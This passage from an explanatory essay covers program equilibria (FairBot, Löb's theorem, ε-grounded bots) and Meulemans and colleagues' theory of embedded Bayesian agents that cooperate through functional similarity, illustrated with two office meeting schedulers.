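| **Dana's scheduler: urgent** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which marking a request as normal is cooperating and marking it as urgent is defecting. Each scheduler gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

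In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it moves. He called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. Critch gives the example of IsMeBot, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate and get 3 each. A player who submitted anything else would face a defector and get at most 1. But if one developer adds even a comment to the code, the texts no longer match and both programs defect.

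*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison of texts with logical proof. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the argument for two identical FairBots. Let P be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If there is a proof of P, FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes P true. The formal system can therefore prove □P → P (if P is provable, then P is true), and by Löb's theorem it can prove P.

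The argument also works for FairBots that different people wrote. Let A mean that the first cooperates and B that the second does. The first cooperates if it can prove B, and the second if it can prove A:

$$\Box B\rightarrow A,\qquad \Box A\rightarrow B$$

A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each, so both programs would cooperate. Löb's theorem then implies "A and B" without assuming that such a proof exists. In the five-and-ten problem, the same theorem leads an agent to take the smaller bill. Here it leads to cooperation because each program acts on a sentence about the other program, not on a conditional sentence about its own rejected options.

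As long as everything the formal system proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it never gets 0. Nobody can gain by replacing one of two FairBots, because the other cooperates only if the replacement does too, and the replacement then gets 3, as FairBot did. However, FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, so it gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting.

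A program can also stop the regress by randomizing. Caspar Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its move. If ε is 0.05 and two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after 20 programs on average, when the last one cooperates and all the others copy it. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) examines pairs in which the two players use different programs of this sort.

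All these methods require code that the other agent can read and analyse. Researchers are far from being able to produce such a proof for a language model with billions of weights. The scheduler would also have to confirm that the code it read is the code its counterpart is running.

### Learning about others from oneself

Meulemans and colleagues developed a theory for agents that can't read each other's code but may have reason to think they are alike. Each of their agent's hypotheses is a whole universe λ that includes the agent, so the agent's own action a can change the weight w of each one:

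$$w(\lambda\mid h,a)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)}$$

Here h is the history and ρ is the weighted average of all the universes. When the agent considers an action, it gives more weight to the universes in which it would take that action, then uses the new weights to predict what everyone else will do.

Suppose neither scheduler has ever dealt with a public holiday, so records of the other scheduler's behaviour can't help Dana's predict what it will do on one. Dana's scheduler works out that it would itself cancel all the day's meetings. It assigns an 80% probability to the two programs having the same code and, if they don't, a 50% probability to the other cancelling. It therefore predicts that the other will cancel with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. An agent that kept its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about everything else would predict 0.5.

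Meulemans and colleagues call such links functional similarities. They can arise because agents have a common origin, such as the same base model, or because agents have separately arrived at the same solution to a problem. For a policy π and an environment ν that contains the other agents, the degree of similarity is:

$$S=\log\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

In the holiday example, the probability that both schedulers cancel is 0.45, but it would be 0.25 under separate beliefs, so S is 0.85 bits. For a universe in which only Dana's scheduler cancels, the two probabilities are 0.05 and 0.25, so S is −2.3 bits.

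A standard theorem puts an upper bound on the total error a Bayesian predictor makes over its lifetime. Taking similarity into account lowers that bound by S in universes where S is positive, and raises it where the agents turn out to differ. Averaged over the agent's own prior, predictions that use similarity are never worse than those that don't, but this guarantee is of little use if the prior is badly wrong.

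Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simplicity leads to such a prior. A program for a universe with two identical agents has to describe the agent only once, so it can be about half as long as a program for two unrelated agents of similar complexity. They prove that a prior of this kind always links the agent's policy to its environment, whichever programming language is used to measure simplicity, and that the link can be arbitrarily strong for some pairs. The theorem doesn't show that any particular pair of schedulers is alike.

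### Equilibria for agents that may be alike

The definition of Nash equilibrium holds the other agents' policies fixed when one agent considers a different move. An agent that thinks its counterpart may be a copy of itself has no reason to assume that the counterpart's policy would stay fixed. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its beliefs, including those about how others' moves correlate with its own. These beliefs must also agree with everything that actually happens.

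Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma meets both conditions. Suppose each agent is almost certain that both will cooperate, and assigns the small remaining probability to both defecting. Each then predicts that if it defected, its counterpart would too. It expects a payoff of 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates, and the outcome matches its prediction. Without that small probability, calculating what its counterpart would do if it defected would again mean dividing zero by zero. Meulemans and colleagues call the requirement that every action keep some probability a grain of uncertainty.

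In an embedded equilibrium, unlike a subjective embedded equilibrium, all the agents share one account of how their policies depend on each other. Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium for some such account, but some embedded equilibria, such as mutual cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, are not Nash equilibria.

The main theorems describe how learning agents eventually behave. They all assume a grain of truth, a grain of uncertainty, and agents that always find the best response to their beliefs.

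| Setting | Further assumption | Play comes close to |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated game in which everyone sees every move | None | A subjective embedded equilibrium |
| The same | All agents have the same beliefs about universes | An embedded equilibrium |
| The same | Each agent treats its own policy as unrelated to the others' | A Nash equilibrium |
| Any environment, with private observations | None | A subjective embedded equilibrium in which the agents' private histories may be correlated |

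A worked example shows how two copies could learn to cooperate. The agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly but care only about the current round, so neither cooperates out of fear of retaliation. They are copies and don't know it. Each starts with a probability α that the other is a copy and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same prior. Let mₖ be the probability that a policy from this prior would defect in each of the first k rounds if its counterpart did too. One draw has to produce those defections if the agents are copies, and two separate draws have to do so if they aren't. After k rounds of mutual defection, therefore:

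$$P(\text{copy})=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

Meulemans and colleagues use payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. With these payoffs, an agent does better by cooperating once this probability is above one half. Suppose that α is 10%, that policies that would keep defecting forever make up 5% of the prior, and that half of the remaining policies drop out each round.

| Rounds of mutual defection | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
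|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the other is a copy | 10% | 17% | 28% | 40% | 50.4% |

Both agents cooperate in the fifth round and keep cooperating because every further match makes them more confident. If α were 4%, the probability would level off at about 45% and they would defect forever. Both outcomes are subjective embedded equilibria. The theory permits cooperation between similar agents but doesn't guarantee it, and the result depends on how much weight they initially give to similarity.

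In environments with private observations, the guarantee is much weaker. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies, however bad, is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. Suppose the scheduler believes that sending a normal request would be a sign that it works in an office where nothing functions. It will never send one, so it will never find out that this belief is wrong. Agents that learn from their own actions may be especially prone to this, because they can treat even considering a different action as evidence that their situation is bad.

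The distinction between the two kinds of agent is also less sharp in this setting. An agent with separate beliefs about itself and its environment can learn to cooperate with a copy of itself too, if it believes that its own move causes the copy's move. That belief is false, but nothing the agent observes contradicts it.

To show that agents with a grain of truth can exist, Meulemans and colleagues extend the work on reflective oracles to whole universes. They also propose an alternative device, which answers questions about a universal predictor's predictions. This predictor itself considers agents that use the device. Unlike a reflective oracle, the device doesn't assign arbitrary results to computations that never finish, but all agents must have the same prior and can look only a limited number of steps ahead.

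Meulemans and colleagues disprove Catt and colleagues' conjecture that Self-AIXI falls short of the best behaviour only in exotic cases. They construct a computable environment, and a language for measuring simplicity, for which an agent that always plans the same number of steps ahead never reaches the best response to its beliefs. Agents that plan further and further ahead avoid this problem.

The paper contains no experiments. Its agents are uncomputable, and Meulemans and colleagues expect any practical approximation to violate the grain of truth condition. They see a parallel with language models, which also learn to predict actions and observations in one sequence. They suggest that agents built on the same model could coordinate with little communication because they are similar. It is an open question whether approximate agents would keep the benefits.

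### How close the match has to be

With the office's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Dana's scheduler can calculate how similar its counterpart has to be. Suppose it expects the other scheduler to match its move with probability p, whichever move it makes. If it cooperates, it gets 3 when the other matches and 0 when it doesn't. If it defects, it gets 1 when the other matches and 5 when it doesn't. Cooperating is better when:

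$$3p>p+5(1-p)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\tfrac57\approx0.71$$

At p = 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting is worth 1.4. At p = 0.5, when the other agent is equally likely to make either move, cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting is worth 3.

Dana's scheduler can't simply read p from the log. Suppose both schedulers have cooperated on 95% of days, independently of each other. Their moves match 90.5% of the time, which is above 5/7. But if Dana's scheduler defected tomorrow, the other would still cooperate with probability 0.95, so defecting would be worth 4.8 and cooperating only 2.85. The better choice depends on how the other scheduler's behaviour varies with that of Dana's. If x is the probability that the other cooperates when Dana's cooperates, and y the probability that the other cooperates when Dana's defects, cooperating is better when 3x is greater than 1 + 4y. Here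 x and y are both 0.95, so defecting is better.

Likewise, the two programs have to be alike in whatever determines this choice, and a similar name or writing style isn't enough. If a colleague changed one setting so that her scheduler always used the urgent mark, it would be almost identical to Dana's but would never cooperate.

### Whether a match gives control

A causal decision theorist accepts the arithmetic and rejects the conclusion. The other scheduler chooses on its own processor, and nothing that Dana's scheduler does now can affect that choice. If the other cooperates, defecting gives 5 instead of 3. If it defects, defecting gives 1 instead of 0. Let q be the probability that the other cooperates, which is the same whatever Dana's scheduler does. The advantage of defecting is then:

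$$[5q+(1-q)]-3q=1+q$$

This is positive for every q. On this view, a high p means that an agent's cooperation would be evidence that the other scheduler cooperates too, but wouldn't cause it to cooperate. An agent that cooperates because p is high is confusing evidence with cause.

Meulemans and colleagues reply that the causal calculation suits an agent outside the system it models. Its choice enters the system from outside, so it is right to treat that choice as an intervention. But an embedded agent's decision is part of how the universe unfolds. If the agent treats its choice as coming from outside, it discards information about what similar agents will do, and two copies that reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3.

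The reply is strongest for exact copies with identical inputs. Their moves can't differ, so one copy can't defect and get 5 while the other cooperates and gets 0, yet the causal argument for defecting depends on treating that outcome as possible. A causal theorist can still insist that neither copy controls the other. But every pair of copies that follows the theory will defect and do worse than if both had cooperated, so the theorist has to explain why control matters more than the result.

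The objection is stronger when the programs are only similar. With p = 0.8, their moves have a one in five chance of differing, so the scheduler can't treat its choice as settling the other program's. The reply then depends on two unsettled questions: whether an agent's own actions should count as evidence, and how far choosing for oneself also means choosing for imperfect copies.

The link between the choices can also disappear. It exists because Dana's scheduler is uncertain about something the two programs share. If the scheduler has read the other program and knows that it always cooperates, the scheduler's own choice gives it no further information about that program. Even an agent that treats its own action as evidence of the other's would then defect and get 5.

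### When the other agent is a user

Dana doesn't run the scheduler's code, and her habits have a different origin. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the scheduler treats its own policy as unrelated to hers, it behaves exactly like an agent that leaves itself out of its hypotheses about the environment. In a repeated game with a user who also learns by Bayesian updating and has a grain of truth, play would approach an ordinary Nash equilibrium. In a single prisoner's dilemma, the scheduler could not justify cooperating on the grounds that the user is similar to it. It need not act against Dana, since its goal is supposed to include her interests, but its reason for helping her has to come from that goal.

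The scheduler still has a causal reason to care how Dana describes it. Suppose it can mark its messages to her as urgent. She thinks there is a 90% chance that it is careful, in which case 5% of its urgent messages are false alarms, and a 10% chance that it is careless, in which case 80% are. After a single false alarm, her probability that it is careful falls to 36% (0.045 / 0.125), and she may ignore the next urgent message. To decide whether to use the mark, the scheduler has to predict this change in her beliefs, which it can do without assuming that she resembles it.

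A shallow set of nested beliefs may be enough for this. Suppose the scheduler used to cut every meeting by a quarter to save time. Dana noticed, and now asks for 60 minutes when she needs 45. A scheduler with no model of her beliefs about it would conclude that her meetings need an hour. One that represents her expectation of a cut can work out that she needs 45 minutes.

If the office has since removed the rule that shortened meetings, Dana's description of the scheduler is out of date. The scheduler needs her description to interpret her request, but it needs its own, current description to choose the length of the meeting. It could also tell her that the rule is gone, so that she can ask for 45 minutes and get them.
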